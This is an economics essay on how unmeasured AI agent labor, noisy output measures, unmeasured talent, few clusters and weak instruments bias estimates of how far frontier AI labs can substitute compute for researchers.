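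The panel's one-third ratio comes from reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. But the $1 billion was an accounting charge for costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the costs were spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and raises the ratio to two-thirds. Because OpenAI's distinction between training and research is unclear, Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

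It then separately estimated the cost of the final training runs of released models. The largest was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch thought had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Denain and Wu put the total for all these final runs at about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The earlier nine-to-one ratio of experiments to final runs comes from this estimate, and it is about 28 times the ratio of one-third used in the panel.

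Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese labs that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so the labs spent roughly 3.4 and 7.1 times as much on other R&D compute. Their budgets were only $141 million and $216 million, so OpenAI's low share for final runs isn't just a result of its size. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of the lab's estimated training cost, and the 90% range for that model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million.

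These figures measure spending, but the panel needs operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so the ratio of research to training compute is probably lower in operations than in spending. Fixed effects would remove lasting differences between labs, but not changes in a lab's ratio over time. Denain and Wu suggest that labs behind the frontier can copy what works and skip experiments. If so, a lab's ratio will rise as it catches up with the leaders. MiniMax fits this explanation and Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence for it is weak.

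If the ratio tripled while the log relative price rose by 3, the raw compute estimate would be ln 3 / 3 = 0.37 too low, so 2.58 would become 2.95. In the frontier experiments model, the same error makes the estimate too high. A rising ratio means that labs could run more experiments than the panel assumes, even as experiments became more expensive relative to wages, so labs were replacing fewer experiments with researchers. With headcount rising by 1% for each 1% rise in the relative price, the σ calculated earlier from steady trends would fall from 0.39 to 0.25. Better data on research compute could therefore widen the gap between the two models' estimates.

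No one has published the ratio of total compute to the largest training run's compute for a single lab over many years. Forethought's research note guesses that the largest training runs had grown faster than total compute, which suggests that the ratio fell and that the raw compute estimate is too high. More recently, the ratio may have risen at OpenAI. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

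A falling ratio is unlikely to explain all of the apparent substitution. The ratio would have to fall more than a hundredfold while the log relative price rose by 3 to turn a true σ of 1 into an estimate of 2.58. A smaller fall could still matter for the estimate of 1.49 in the sample from 2020 on. If the log relative price rose by only 2 in that period, a 2.7-fold fall in the ratio would produce that estimate from a true σ of 1.

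### Uncounted AI labor

Since 2025, AI systems have done a growing share of the work that counts as research labor in the equation. An economist who extends the panel and still measures labor by headcount will overstate compute per unit of labor. If the AI systems cost as much per unit of work as people do, the estimate of σ is biased toward substitution. For example, suppose σ is 0.8 and the price of labor relative to compute doubles, so a lab wants 74% more compute per unit of labor. If AI systems add half as much labor as the human staff provide, compute per employee rises 2.6-fold and the estimate of σ is 1.39.

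The bias is different if AI labor is nearly free. AI labor then acts like a gain in each researcher's productivity, so the measured wage overstates the price of a unit of research work. In the same example, the estimate would be 0.92. At a true σ of 2, it would be 1.42, so cheap AI labor can make the inputs look less substitutable than they are.

The amount of AI labor is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. The figure for July was $162, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування*. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent growth rate from the same kind of spending data. Given that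 median, and with the top tenth of users each using more than $7,000 a day, the average must be at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is probably well below the prices it charges customers.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. The agents' working time had first exceeded the researchers' only in June. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, since people had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

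If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's and cost the same, true labor would be 4.1 times headcount. Suppose an economist extends one lab's data to 2026, the relative price keeps rising 1.7-fold a year, and headcount understates labor in this way only in the last year. The estimate of σ would then rise by 0.09 if the data start in 2014, but by 0.53 if they start in 2022. If an agent's hour is worth only a tenth of a researcher's, the increases are 0.02 and 0.10. The published estimates avoid most of this problem because they stop in 2024, and leaving out that year barely changes them.

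Another error is to count the computing power that runs the agents as research compute. The agents do the work of researchers, so the cost of running them belongs with labor. If a lab spends $100 million each on researchers, experiments and agents, its research compute costs half as much as its labor. The error would make research compute appear to cost twice as much as labor. If spending on agents grew while chips were getting cheaper, the error would look like strong substitution between researchers and experiments, even if the lab had only replaced people with AI systems.

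Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on computing for their internal AI researchers, or how fast that spending is growing. Labs probably have the figures, since they track their computing closely. Chan and colleagues propose a measure that would count computing for internal agents separately from experiments, but they rate this information as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much computing power a lab has and how productively it uses it.

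## Noisy research output and unmeasured talent

An output-based estimate needs a measure of research results in addition to data on labor and compute, which contain errors of their own. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) made the main early attempt at such an estimate in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*. They studied published computer vision models because papers in that field report results on the same public tests.

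### The computer-vision study

The sample has 136 models from 2012 to 2021. Of these, 96 sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection, and 40 locate objects in pictures from the COCO dataset. For each model, the three economists estimated the compute used to train it and the "human capital" of its authors, a score for their number and quality.

They measured output as the improvement over a baseline. If *P* is the model's accuracy and $P_0$ is the median accuracy of the models that papers of the time used for comparison, the improvement is

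$$g=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}-\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}$$

This formula gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Going from 95% to 96% counts for 0.23, almost as much as going from 75% to 80%, which counts for 0.29.

They then regressed the log of *g* on log compute and log human capital, with a separate constant for each year to absorb the knowledge all researchers shared at the time. A 1% increase in compute was associated with 0.145% more output (standard error 0.022), and a 1% increase in human capital with 0.278% more (standard error 0.088). One of the paper's robustness tables gives 0.132 and 0.245 for what looks like the same regression. To estimate σ, they added the squared difference between the two logs, as in the Kmenta approximation, and repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates clustered tightly around 1, which they took as support for the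 Cobb–Douglas form.

Whitfill and Wu's four-lab panel has plain headcounts and no measure of output, but its most important difference from the computer-vision study is probably that its compute variable is meant to capture experiments. In the computer-vision study, compute is the amount used to train the model being tested, and a larger training run raises a model's accuracy even without new ideas. Besiroglu and colleagues show that their output measure implies the same kind of power law between compute and error that studies of scaling have found. Their σ therefore describes how far better authors can make up for a smaller training run in getting a good test score, which may differ from how far researchers can make up for fewer experiments in finding better algorithms.

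### How units can force the estimate toward 1

The estimate near 1 may also be an artifact of units. The Kmenta approximation requires both inputs to be measured relative to a reference point before squaring. Besiroglu and colleagues square the log of human capital minus the log of compute, and they do not mention rescaling. They measure compute in arithmetic operations, and a training run takes a huge number of them, while human capital has no natural unit.

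To see why this matters, let *c* and *s* be log compute and log human capital, and let *m* be the typical gap between them. The correct squared term is $\delta(c-s-m)^2$. Multiplying it out gives

$$\delta(c-s)^2-2\delta m(c-s)+\delta m^2$$

A regression on the unscaled square recovers the right δ, because the remaining terms are linear and the other coefficients can absorb them. Absorbing them lowers compute's coefficient by 2δ*m* and raises human capital's by the same amount. The formula for σ divides by the product of these two coefficients, so if *m* is large, the product is large too and the formula gives a value very close to 1.

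Suppose a typical model takes 10¹⁹ operations to train and a typical team has a human-capital score of 1, so that *m* is about 44. The table shows what the calculation would give without rescaling, starting from the published elasticities of 0.145 and 0.278.

| True σ | Compute coefficient | Human-capital coefficient | Calculated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.31 | −3.89 | 1.002 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | −0.76 | 1.011 |
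| 1.25 | −0.69 | 1.11 | 0.990 |
| 2 | −1.94 | 2.36 | 0.996 |

Every estimate is within about 1% of 1, but on the wrong side of it. The paper reports values slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data and interprets them as a hint of substitution. If the inputs were unscaled, these values would instead hint at complementarity. A negative coefficient on one of the inputs would reveal the problem, but the paper shows only the distribution of σ, not the coefficients behind it. Unless the inputs were rescaled, the tight cluster around 1 is no evidence for Cobb–Douglas.

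The paper's formula also assumes that the two elasticities sum to 1, when they sum to 0.42. This error pushes the estimate away from 1, but not by nearly enough to offset the effect of the units.

Even with correct units, the approximation biases the estimate of σ toward 1 when the data are very spread out, though less than with incorrect units. It treats the penalty for a lopsided mix of compute and talent as growing with the square of the imbalance, but under a true CES function the penalty eventually grows more slowly. The compute of the ImageNet models spans four orders of magnitude. If the compute–talent ratio were spread evenly over such a range, with equal weights and no noise, a true σ of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.61.

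### Random noise in output and in inputs

Random error in measured output is the least harmful problem in this kind of regression. If the error in log output is unrelated to the inputs, it makes the slope estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

The paper's published log likelihood, a measure of fit, implies that the unexplained part of log output has a standard deviation of about 0.53, so a typical result differs from its prediction by a factor of 1.7. That is a lot of noise, but the sample is fairly large and compute varies enormously. If the log ratio of the inputs has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error on the squared term would be roughly 0.008. With correct units, this would be precise enough to distinguish σ = 0.5 (a coefficient of −0.048) from σ = 1. It would not be precise enough to distinguish σ = 1 from σ = 0.83 (a coefficient of −0.010), the lower end of Forethought's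 guess for AI research.

Errors in measured output are harmless only if they are symmetrical in the log, and errors in the improvement over a baseline are not quite symmetrical. Suppose measured improvements are off by 0.03 in either direction with equal probability. A downward error lowers the log more than an equal upward error raises it, so the average log understates the true improvement. The understatement is a negligible 0.2% for a true improvement of 0.5, but about 20% for one of 0.05. If weak results come mainly from teams with little compute, this biases the estimate toward complementarity.

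Noise in software research also tends to come in jumps. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, plot the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Efficiency improved in small steps until 2020, when it jumped after the developers added neural networks. A single jump like this can dominate a short series. They also report that in many fields no measure of research inputs predicts progress significantly better than assuming that inputs have no effect. Such data are too weak to estimate the squared term, which is a much finer detail than whether inputs matter at all.

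Random error in the inputs biases the result, and it affects the squared term most. If true variation makes up 80% of the variance in the measured log ratio, and both it and the error are normally distributed, an ordinary slope on that ratio shrinks to 80% of its true value, but the coefficient on the squared ratio shrinks to 64%. With the other coefficients unchanged, a true σ of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.61 and a true σ of 2 as 1.47. If the other two coefficients also shrank to 80%, the bias would be smaller, with estimates of 0.56 and 1.67.

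Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge such noise. They count only the final training run, although teams usually do many smaller trial runs first, and the ratio of total to final compute surely differs between papers. They warn that this lowers the estimated return to compute, but they don't discuss its effect on σ. They also point out that errors of this size are small compared with the variation in compute, which spans four orders of magnitude. This is a fair defense for the ImageNet models, but a weaker one for the COCO models, whose compute spans only two orders of magnitude.

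### Benchmark ceilings and the choice of output measure

Measurement errors that depend on a lab's mix of researchers and compute are more dangerous than random noise, because they can move the estimated elasticity of substitution from one side of 1 to the other. Benchmarks with a maximum score are one source of such errors. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, note that accuracy measures cannot grow forever, and that models already score perfectly on a well-known test of recognizing handwritten digits.

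The formula for *g* stretches the scale near 100%, which helps only if 100% is attainable. Suppose 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, so the best possible score is 95%. A model that goes from 90% to 92% has closed two fifths of the remaining gap, but the formula assumes a gap of 10 points, so *g* captures less than half of the true improvement. Suppose also that this happens only to teams with ten times the typical compute per researcher, and that the true σ is 1 with equal weights. Comparing those teams with a typical team and a team at a tenth of the typical ratio would then give an estimate of 0.60. This would wrongly suggest that extra compute does little without more researchers, because the test has little room left to show improvement. If the teams with a balanced mix were at the ceiling instead, the estimate would be biased toward substitution.

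Douglas and Verstyuk tried to avoid benchmark ceilings by using an index that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets and keeps adding new ones. They compared this index and several other output measures with the output predicted by a Cobb–Douglas function of US computing capacity and headcount. They imposed σ = 1 and set compute's weight at 0.20, the share of R&D organizations' output that doesn't go to payroll, so their results don't test how far researchers and compute substitute for each other.

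Their comparison shows how much the choice of output measure matters. Papers and patents mostly lie above the prediction in earlier decades and below it in the last one. Benchmark measures, especially chess program ratings, show the reverse. Computing grew far faster than headcount over the same period, so an economist who fitted a squared term to these data could find that researchers and compute are complements when counting papers but substitutes when using chess ratings, with identical inputs. The deviations could also mean that compute's weight is slightly off, or that AI's share of all computing, which the model holds constant, has risen. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

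For frontier labs, the natural output measure is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns that the labs could clear up. They mention that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, but only for a model that is very small by current standards. Erdil and colleagues point out that some software innovations save much more compute in large applications than in small ones. A lab with a lot of compute may specialize in those innovations. A measure tied to a small target would miss them, so the lab would look unproductive for its size and the estimate would be biased toward complementarity.

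### Selective publication and release dates

Researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results, and the computer-vision regression excludes some of these results because the log of the improvement is undefined when a model fails to beat its baseline. This selection is strongest for teams with few resources, because they need luck to get a result good enough to be published and included.

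Suppose the true σ is 1, output has the scatter estimated above, and teams publish only results that meet a fixed threshold, which the average team with a tenth of the typical compute just reaches. Such teams' published results are then about 50% better than their usual work, compared with 27% for teams with typical compute and 11% for those with ten times as much. This makes teams with little compute look more capable than they are. The estimated elasticity of compute falls from 0.145 to about 0.08, and if human capital's elasticity doesn't change, the estimated σ is about 1.2. The bias is toward substitution because the boost shrinks quickly at first and then levels off, which makes output curve upward as compute rises.

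Besiroglu and colleagues worried about a different kind of selection. Their sample includes only papers that reported enough detail to calculate compute, and they suspect that teams with large budgets report more and also use their chips more efficiently. They expect any bias to raise the estimated return to compute, but they think it is small because leading conferences encourage authors to report their hardware. Selection on results could also be present, and the two biases would then partly cancel in compute's elasticity, though not necessarily in σ.

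In a panel of lab-years, output can be recorded in a later year than the inputs that produced it. The computer-vision study largely avoids this problem because each paper's inputs and results belong to the same project. A lab that rents ten times as much compute in the autumn may not release the resulting model until the following summer. Its first year then combines an extremely lopsided input mix with output from the previous year's inputs. Its second year, when hiring has caught up, combines a more balanced mix with a strong new model. Both observations make an unbalanced mix look less productive than it is, which biases the estimate toward complementarity. A delay that is the same every year does less harm if inputs grow steadily, because the constant term absorbs it. But labs acquire compute in large blocks, so steady growth describes individual labs poorly.

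### Ideas from other labs

Much of what a lab achieves depends on research it didn't pay for. This complicated Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research on language models. Counting papers on language processing leaves out work such as residual connections, a design from computer vision that language models use. They also tried measuring research input by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, which leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. They think this omission makes returns to research look lower than they are, because academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than the labs'.

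The direction of the bias in σ depends on which labs borrow most from others. A lab with many chips and few researchers might mainly copy published methods and run them at a larger scale. Its chips then appear to have replaced researchers, although researchers elsewhere developed the methods. A university group with little compute might start from a model that a company has already trained, so talent appears to have replaced compute. In both cases, a group with a lopsided mix of researchers and compute gets good results, which biases the estimate toward substitution. The bias would be toward complementarity if labs with a balanced mix were the best at absorbing outside ideas, but it's harder to think of a reason why they would be.

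The computer-vision study deals with this fairly well. Its yearly constants remove the effect of knowledge that everyone shares, and another control marks models that used extra training data or started from a previously trained model. Both rely on the field's openness. Besiroglu and colleagues concede that if some skilled teams keep secrets, the effect of those secrets is counted as the teams' human capital in the regression. A common stock of knowledge is a much less plausible assumption for companies that no longer describe how they train their best models.

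A more basic limit is that Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, roughly threefold a year, and had to assume that it was constant. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. By taking compute's weight from spending shares, they could estimate overall returns from one average rate. But σ can't be identified from that rate, because doing so requires knowing whether output fell short in the years when compute most outpaced staff.

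### Talent in the price-based equation

Headcount treats a famous scientist and a new graduate as equal amounts of labor. Suppose a lab replaces its researchers with half as many people who are each twice as productive and earn twice as much. Its effective research labor, wage bill and compute are all unchanged, so it has not substituted compute for labor. But compute per head and the wage have both doubled, which gives a slope of exactly 1 on the price-based plot.

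The general result follows from the efficiency formula used earlier for technical progress. Let *q* be the percentage by which average talent rises when the measured relative price rises by 1%. The estimate then tends to

$$\sigma+(1-\sigma)q$$

| *q* | Estimate if true σ is 0.5 | Estimate if true σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

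If better-paid staff are more talented, *q* is positive and the estimate is biased toward 1. Over a whole decade, *q* is probably well below 1, because most of the movement in the relative price came from cheaper chips. If the relative price rose 20-fold while average talent rose 1.8-fold, *q* would be about 0.2, and the raw compute estimate of 2.58 would imply a true σ of about 3. Adding year effects would raise *q*, because many of the remaining pay differences reflect differences in talent.

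Average talent can also fall as labs grow. Erdil and colleagues cite work arguing that the next researcher a field hires is less productive than the average one already there. If labs lowered their hiring standards while chips got cheaper, *q* would be negative and the estimate would be biased away from 1. This could help explain the impossible estimate of −0.10 in the frontier experiments model. With *q* at −0.2 and training compute held fixed, a true σ of 0.08 would produce that estimate.

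The formula assumes that the wage data record the higher pay of better staff, but for about half of its lab-years, the four-lab panel uses the salary of a standard grade of research scientist. If a lab hires mostly top researchers, that salary may not change. Compute per head still rises, and a regression attributes the rise to changes in the measured price. When pay is proportional to talent but the data don't record the higher pay, the estimate tends to σ + *q*. If talent was rising, this biases the estimate toward substitution at any σ. With *q* at 0.2, the estimate of 2.58 would imply a true σ of about 2.4. The same improvement in staff can therefore make the published figure too low or too high, depending on the source of the wage data.

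Douglas and Verstyuk defend using plain headcount by noting that wages in computing occupations have kept a constant premium over the average wage since 1970. This is some evidence that the quality of the whole profession has been stable, but we can infer little from it about the few people who do research at the leading labs.

### Talent in the output-based equation

Unmeasured talent distorts output-based estimates most when the best researchers work where compute is plentiful, as they plausibly do. Each researcher at such a lab does the work of several, so the lab's mix of researchers and compute is reasonable. Measured by headcount, though, the lab has an enormous amount of compute per researcher and seems to produce excellent results despite an unbalanced mix.

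Three hypothetical labs have the same headcount and equal weights on the two inputs. One has a tenth of the typical amount of compute, one has the typical amount, and one has ten times the typical amount. The true σ is 0.5. The table shows what the Kmenta approximation gives for σ, assuming constant returns to scale.

| Productivity of the compute-rich lab's researchers | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Same as elsewhere | 0.54 |
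| Four times as high | 1.04 |
| Six times as high | 1.60 |

Researchers and compute can look like substitutes even when they are strong complements. If the researchers at the compute-poor lab were four times as productive instead, the estimate would barely move, to 0.56, because their lab can't make much use of their talent. The bias therefore depends on how talent and compute are matched, so knowing that some labs have better people isn't enough to correct for it.

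The best evidence on how much talent matters comes from outside the frontier labs. In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced about 22,000 of their former students and postdocs who took jobs in the United States. Companies that hired these people became 8–13% more productive, and the gains grew over time. Earlier work on hiring AI workers in general had found no significant effect on productivity growth, which suggests that the quality of hires matters more than their number. But successful companies may also attract elite graduates more easily, so hiring them may not account for all of the 8–13% gain.

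A gain of this size would be enough to badly bias an estimate of σ. If labs with twice the typical compute–labor ratio were 8% more productive because of their staff, and labs with half the typical ratio had no such advantage, an economist comparing the two groups with typical labs would estimate σ as 2.8 when its true value was 1.

Firm fixed effects absorb lasting differences in talent between labs, but not changes in who works there. If two labs have 1,000 researchers each, and 20 people who account for a quarter of the first lab's effective labor move to the second, headcounts change by only 2%. At σ = 1 and equal weights, the first lab's output falls by 13% and the second's rises by 12%. If the 20 moved because the second lab had just bought more compute, its output rises at the same time as its compute per head, but the extra compute didn't cause that 12% rise. The estimate is then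 biased toward substitution, even with fixed effects. Competition for a few well-known researchers makes such moves more likely. Headcount alone wouldn't reveal the shift in talent, but a lab's average wage would, to the extent that pay reflects researchers' value.

### Measuring human capital with a neural network

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure talent directly. They trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citation count and the prestige of the journal or conference that would publish it. The inputs described the authors at the time of publication, including their earlier papers and citations, the grants their institutions had received, and the institutions' rankings. The network compressed these inputs into a single number, the human-capital score, and used it to make both predictions.

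On 4,081 held-out papers, the network's score explained more than 55% of the variation in citations and journal rank, four to five times as much as common measures such as an author's earlier citations. It also worked for teams of junior researchers, whose records are too short for most other measures to be useful. This matters in a young field, where a first-year doctoral student may have written the most important paper of the year.

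The three economists acknowledge that predicting citations is not the same as measuring talent. Citations and journal rank are imperfect signs of scientific merit, and the score shares their flaws. Rich and highly ranked institutions also probably have more compute, and papers that use a lot of compute may attract more citations for that reason. Some of what the score counts as human capital could therefore be access to chips, which would make it hard to separate human capital from compute when estimating σ.

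The score also has no natural unit or zero. The network's predictions are linear functions of the score, so one could add 10 to every team's score, adjust the constants and predict citations equally well. But the regression uses the *log* of the score. Two teams that score 1 and 2 differ by 0.69 in logs, but after adding 10 they differ by only 0.09, so the elasticity must be eight times as large to fit the same difference in output. Rescaling the inputs to a reference point doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the scores without moving the zero. The figure of 0.278 for human capital, and any σ calculated from it, therefore depend partly on a zero point that the citation data can't determine.

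Applying the method to frontier labs would require records of who works on what and public records of their earlier research. Author lists on published papers supply this for computer vision. For an AI company's unpublished work, the nearest substitute would be its internal records of staff and projects, and pay might be a better guide to a researcher's value than citations to papers from graduate school.

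## What four labs and 27 observations can show

Unmeasured talent, shared trends and growing data errors all bias the estimate of σ, and more data of the same kind would not remove the bias. A small sample also makes the estimate imprecise, because chance can move it up or down, but more data would reduce this error. Suppose the true σ is 1, an unmeasured trend adds 0.5 to the estimate, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.66, as in the raw compute model. About two thirds of the time, an economist would get an estimate between 0.84 and 2.16. With a hundred times as many independent observations, the standard error would fall to 0.07, and the economist would be confident in an estimate close to 1.5, which is still about 0.5 too high.

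### Why clustered standard errors are too small

The simplest formula for a standard error treats every lab-year as independent. That is implausible here, because a lab that used unusually large amounts of compute in 2019 probably did so in 2020 too. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a rule for how far off the simple formula is. If each lab has *M* years of data and the yearly contributions to the estimate have a correlation of ρ within a lab, the true variance is 1 + (*M* − 1)ρ times what the formula gives. With seven years per lab and a ρ of 0.5, the true standard error is twice what the formula gives.

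Clustered standard errors allow for this correlation without estimating it. In the price-based regression with firm fixed effects, the estimate $\hat\sigma$ is a weighted average of the slopes that each lab's data would give alone. Let $\hat\sigma_g$ be lab *g*'s own slope and $\omega_g$ its weight, which is its share of the total price variation within labs. The clustered standard error is then

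$$\sqrt{c\sum_g\omega_g^2\left(\hat\sigma_g-\hat\sigma\right)^2}$$

where *c* is a small-sample correction, about 1.6 here. Each lab's years collapse into a single number, so any pattern of errors within a lab is allowed. The standard error measures how much the labs' slopes disagree. It assumes that errors at different labs are unrelated, which an industry-wide boom would violate.

The formula works well when there are many labs. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that with five to thirty clusters, standard tests can too often find effects that aren't there, and this panel has only four labs. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, there is no safe number of clusters, since 20 can be enough in very favorable cases and 200 can be too few in unfavorable ones.

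Very unequal clusters are among the unfavorable cases. If the relative price rose at the same steady rate at every lab, a lab's weight would be proportional to *T*(*T*² − 1), where *T* is its number of years of data. The table again assigns the panel's two unexplained observations to the founding years of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Lab | Lab-years | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 11 | 55.6% |
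| OpenAI | 10 | 41.7% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.3% |

MacKinnon and colleagues point out that a sample with five large clusters and fifteen tiny ones effectively has five clusters, and by the same reasoning this panel of four labs effectively has two.

The published results are consistent with this. DeepMind's slope is 2.30 and the estimate for the whole panel is 2.58, so with these weights the average slope for the other labs, which is nearly all OpenAI's, must be about 2.9. Putting the two slopes into the formula gives a standard error of about 0.28, most of the reported 0.34, so the reported figure mainly reflects the difference between these two slopes. If OpenAI's slope had also been 2.30, the standard error would have been close to zero, even though agreement between two labs in the same industry proves little.

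The standard error also tends to be too small because a lab with a large weight pulls the overall estimate toward its own slope. DeepMind has more than half the weight, so its slope can't be very far from the weighted average. If one lab had all the weight, the formula would give a standard error of zero.

MacKinnon and colleagues find that a jackknife, which repeats the regression leaving out one cluster at a time, usually gives more reliable tests. With the weights in the table, leaving out DeepMind would raise the raw compute estimate to about 2.9, and leaving out OpenAI would lower it to about 2.3. The jackknife standard error is about 0.40. That is probably still too small with effectively two labs, and it doesn't account for error in the data.

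### Recomputed confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus the standard error times a critical value. The usual value, 1.96, is correct only in large samples. With few clusters, economists usually take the critical value from a *t* distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The weighted gaps between the labs' slopes and the overall estimate must add up to zero, so with four labs only three can vary freely. The critical value for three degrees of freedom is 3.18.

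The table applies both values to Whitfill and Wu's main estimates. The last row uses the critical value for one degree of freedom, on the view that the panel effectively has two labs.

| Critical value | Standard error | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | With simulated data error | 1.30 to 3.87 | −0.92 to 0.72 |
| 3.18 | Clustered only | 1.50 to 3.67 | −0.66 to 0.46 |
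| 3.18 | With simulated data error | 0.49 to 4.67 | −1.44 to 1.23 |
| 12.71 | With simulated data error | −5.8 to 10.9 | −5.4 to 5.2 |

With 1.96, both intervals exclude σ = 1, so one model seems to establish substitution and the other complementarity. With 3.18 and the standard errors that allow for data error, neither interval excludes 1. Both contain every value from 0.49 to 1.23, so a true σ of 0.8, for example, is compatible with either model's estimate. (The overlap is not a formal test of whether the two estimates differ, because they come from the same data.)

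The choice of standard error matters as much as the critical value. If the data were perfectly accurate, both intervals would still exclude 1 at a critical value of 3.18. The case against a firm conclusion therefore depends partly on the two economists' judgment about how much noise to add to the data. With the standard error of 0.30 from their earlier draft, instead of the paper's 0.42, the interval for the frontier experiments model is −1.06 to 0.85, which excludes 1.

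The correction to 3.18 is rough. The theory behind it assumes that clusters are equal in size and that errors in distant years of a lab's history are nearly unrelated. Neither assumption suits labs with two to 11 years of trending data. MacKinnon and colleagues say intervals from this distribution are often still much too narrow when there are few clusters.

It is also unclear how well the simulated standard errors suit any *t* distribution. According to the draft, the economists combined simulated noise with a clustered bootstrap, which usually builds artificial panels by drawing whole labs at random, with replacement. With four draws, one artificial panel in 16 contains neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, so the estimate comes from the other two labs, which have about six years of data between them. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this kind of bootstrap can produce far too many false findings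 in some cases and far too few in others. In the published results for the sample from 2020 on, the standard error is oddly smaller with simulated data error (0.63) than without it (0.67), which is consistent with such problems.

A placebo regression could show how unreliable the standard errors are. An economist would replace the relative price with a computer-generated series that drifts at random, run the regression, and repeat this thousands of times. A valid 5% test should find an effect of the meaningless series in about 5% of the runs. If it finds one in 40% of them, a significant result from the real prices is only weak evidence of an effect.

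### The wild cluster bootstrap

For most clustered data, MacKinnon and colleagues instead recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which calculates the critical value from the data. To test whether σ = 1, an economist first fits the regression with σ fixed at 1 and records the error for each lab-year. The economist then tosses a coin for each lab and, if it lands heads, reverses the signs of all that lab's errors. Adding the errors back to the fitted values creates an artificial panel in which σ is 1. The economist estimates σ from this panel, calculates how many standard errors the estimate is from 1, and repeats the process. If the artificial panels rarely produce a distance as large as the one in the real data, the economist rejects σ = 1.

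With four labs, there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns of coin tosses. One of them changes no signs, which reproduces the real data. The pattern that reverses every sign gives an estimate the same number of standard errors from 1, in the other direction. At least two of the 16 artificial panels therefore match the real estimate's distance from 1 in standard errors, so the two-sided *p*-value cannot be lower than 2/16, or 12.5%. The test can't reject σ = 1 at the 5% level even if the estimate is 25. A one-sided test can't either, because its minimum *p*-value is 1/16, or 6.25%.

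Software can hide this limit. The formula in MacKinnon and colleagues' guide counts only artificial results strictly larger than the real one, so with four labs it could give a *p*-value of zero just because it excludes the two artificial results that tie with the real one.

A variant multiplies each lab's errors by one of six numbers instead of only reversing signs. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 patterns, so *p*-values below 5% become possible. MacKinnon and colleagues say it sometimes works much better than randomly reversing signs when there are very few clusters. But the extra patterns are new combinations of the same four labs' errors, and nearly all the weight is still on two labs. The theoretical results supporting the method with few clusters require the explanatory variables to behave similarly in each cluster, which is hard to believe of DeepMind's 11 years and DeepSeek's two.

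### Weak instruments

Whitfill and Wu's instrumental estimates, which use local wages, are close to their ordinary ones. This is more reassuring if local wages predict the relative price well, which the "first-stage F" measures. It is 124.9 in the raw compute model and 9.9 in the frontier experiments model. A common rule of thumb treats values below 10 as weak.

A weak instrument tends to pull the instrumental estimate toward the ordinary one. The first stage fits the relative price in this particular sample, so its predictions also reflect some chance movements in the price, including the endogenous ones that the instrument was supposed to remove. If local wages had no real connection to the relative price, the predictions would consist only of such chance movements, and the instrumental estimate would center on the ordinary one. The two would then tend to agree even if the ordinary estimate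 were badly biased.

In regressions with several instruments, a common approximation is that about 1/F of the original bias remains, or 10% at an F of 9.9. With a single instrument, the bias is usually smaller, but the estimate can be erratic. The larger problem for the frontier experiments model is therefore imprecision. With a critical value of 3.18, the interval around its instrumental estimate of 0.13 runs from −1.10 to 1.35. MacKinnon and colleagues decline to advise on instruments with clustered data because neither the theory nor the simulations are good enough. They cite a survey that found reliable methods for weak instruments when errors are independent and equally variable, but not in general when errors are clustered.

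The high F in the raw compute model is not reassuring either. If it is an ordinary F that ignores clustering, local wages account for about 85% of the variation in the relative price within labs. Local pay can't have caused that much of it, because most of the variation comes from better chips. Wages and the relative price probably just share a trend, as in a spurious regression. When the model also includes training compute, which grew throughout the period too, local wages account for only 32% of the remaining variation by the same calculation. This drop supports the shared-trend explanation.

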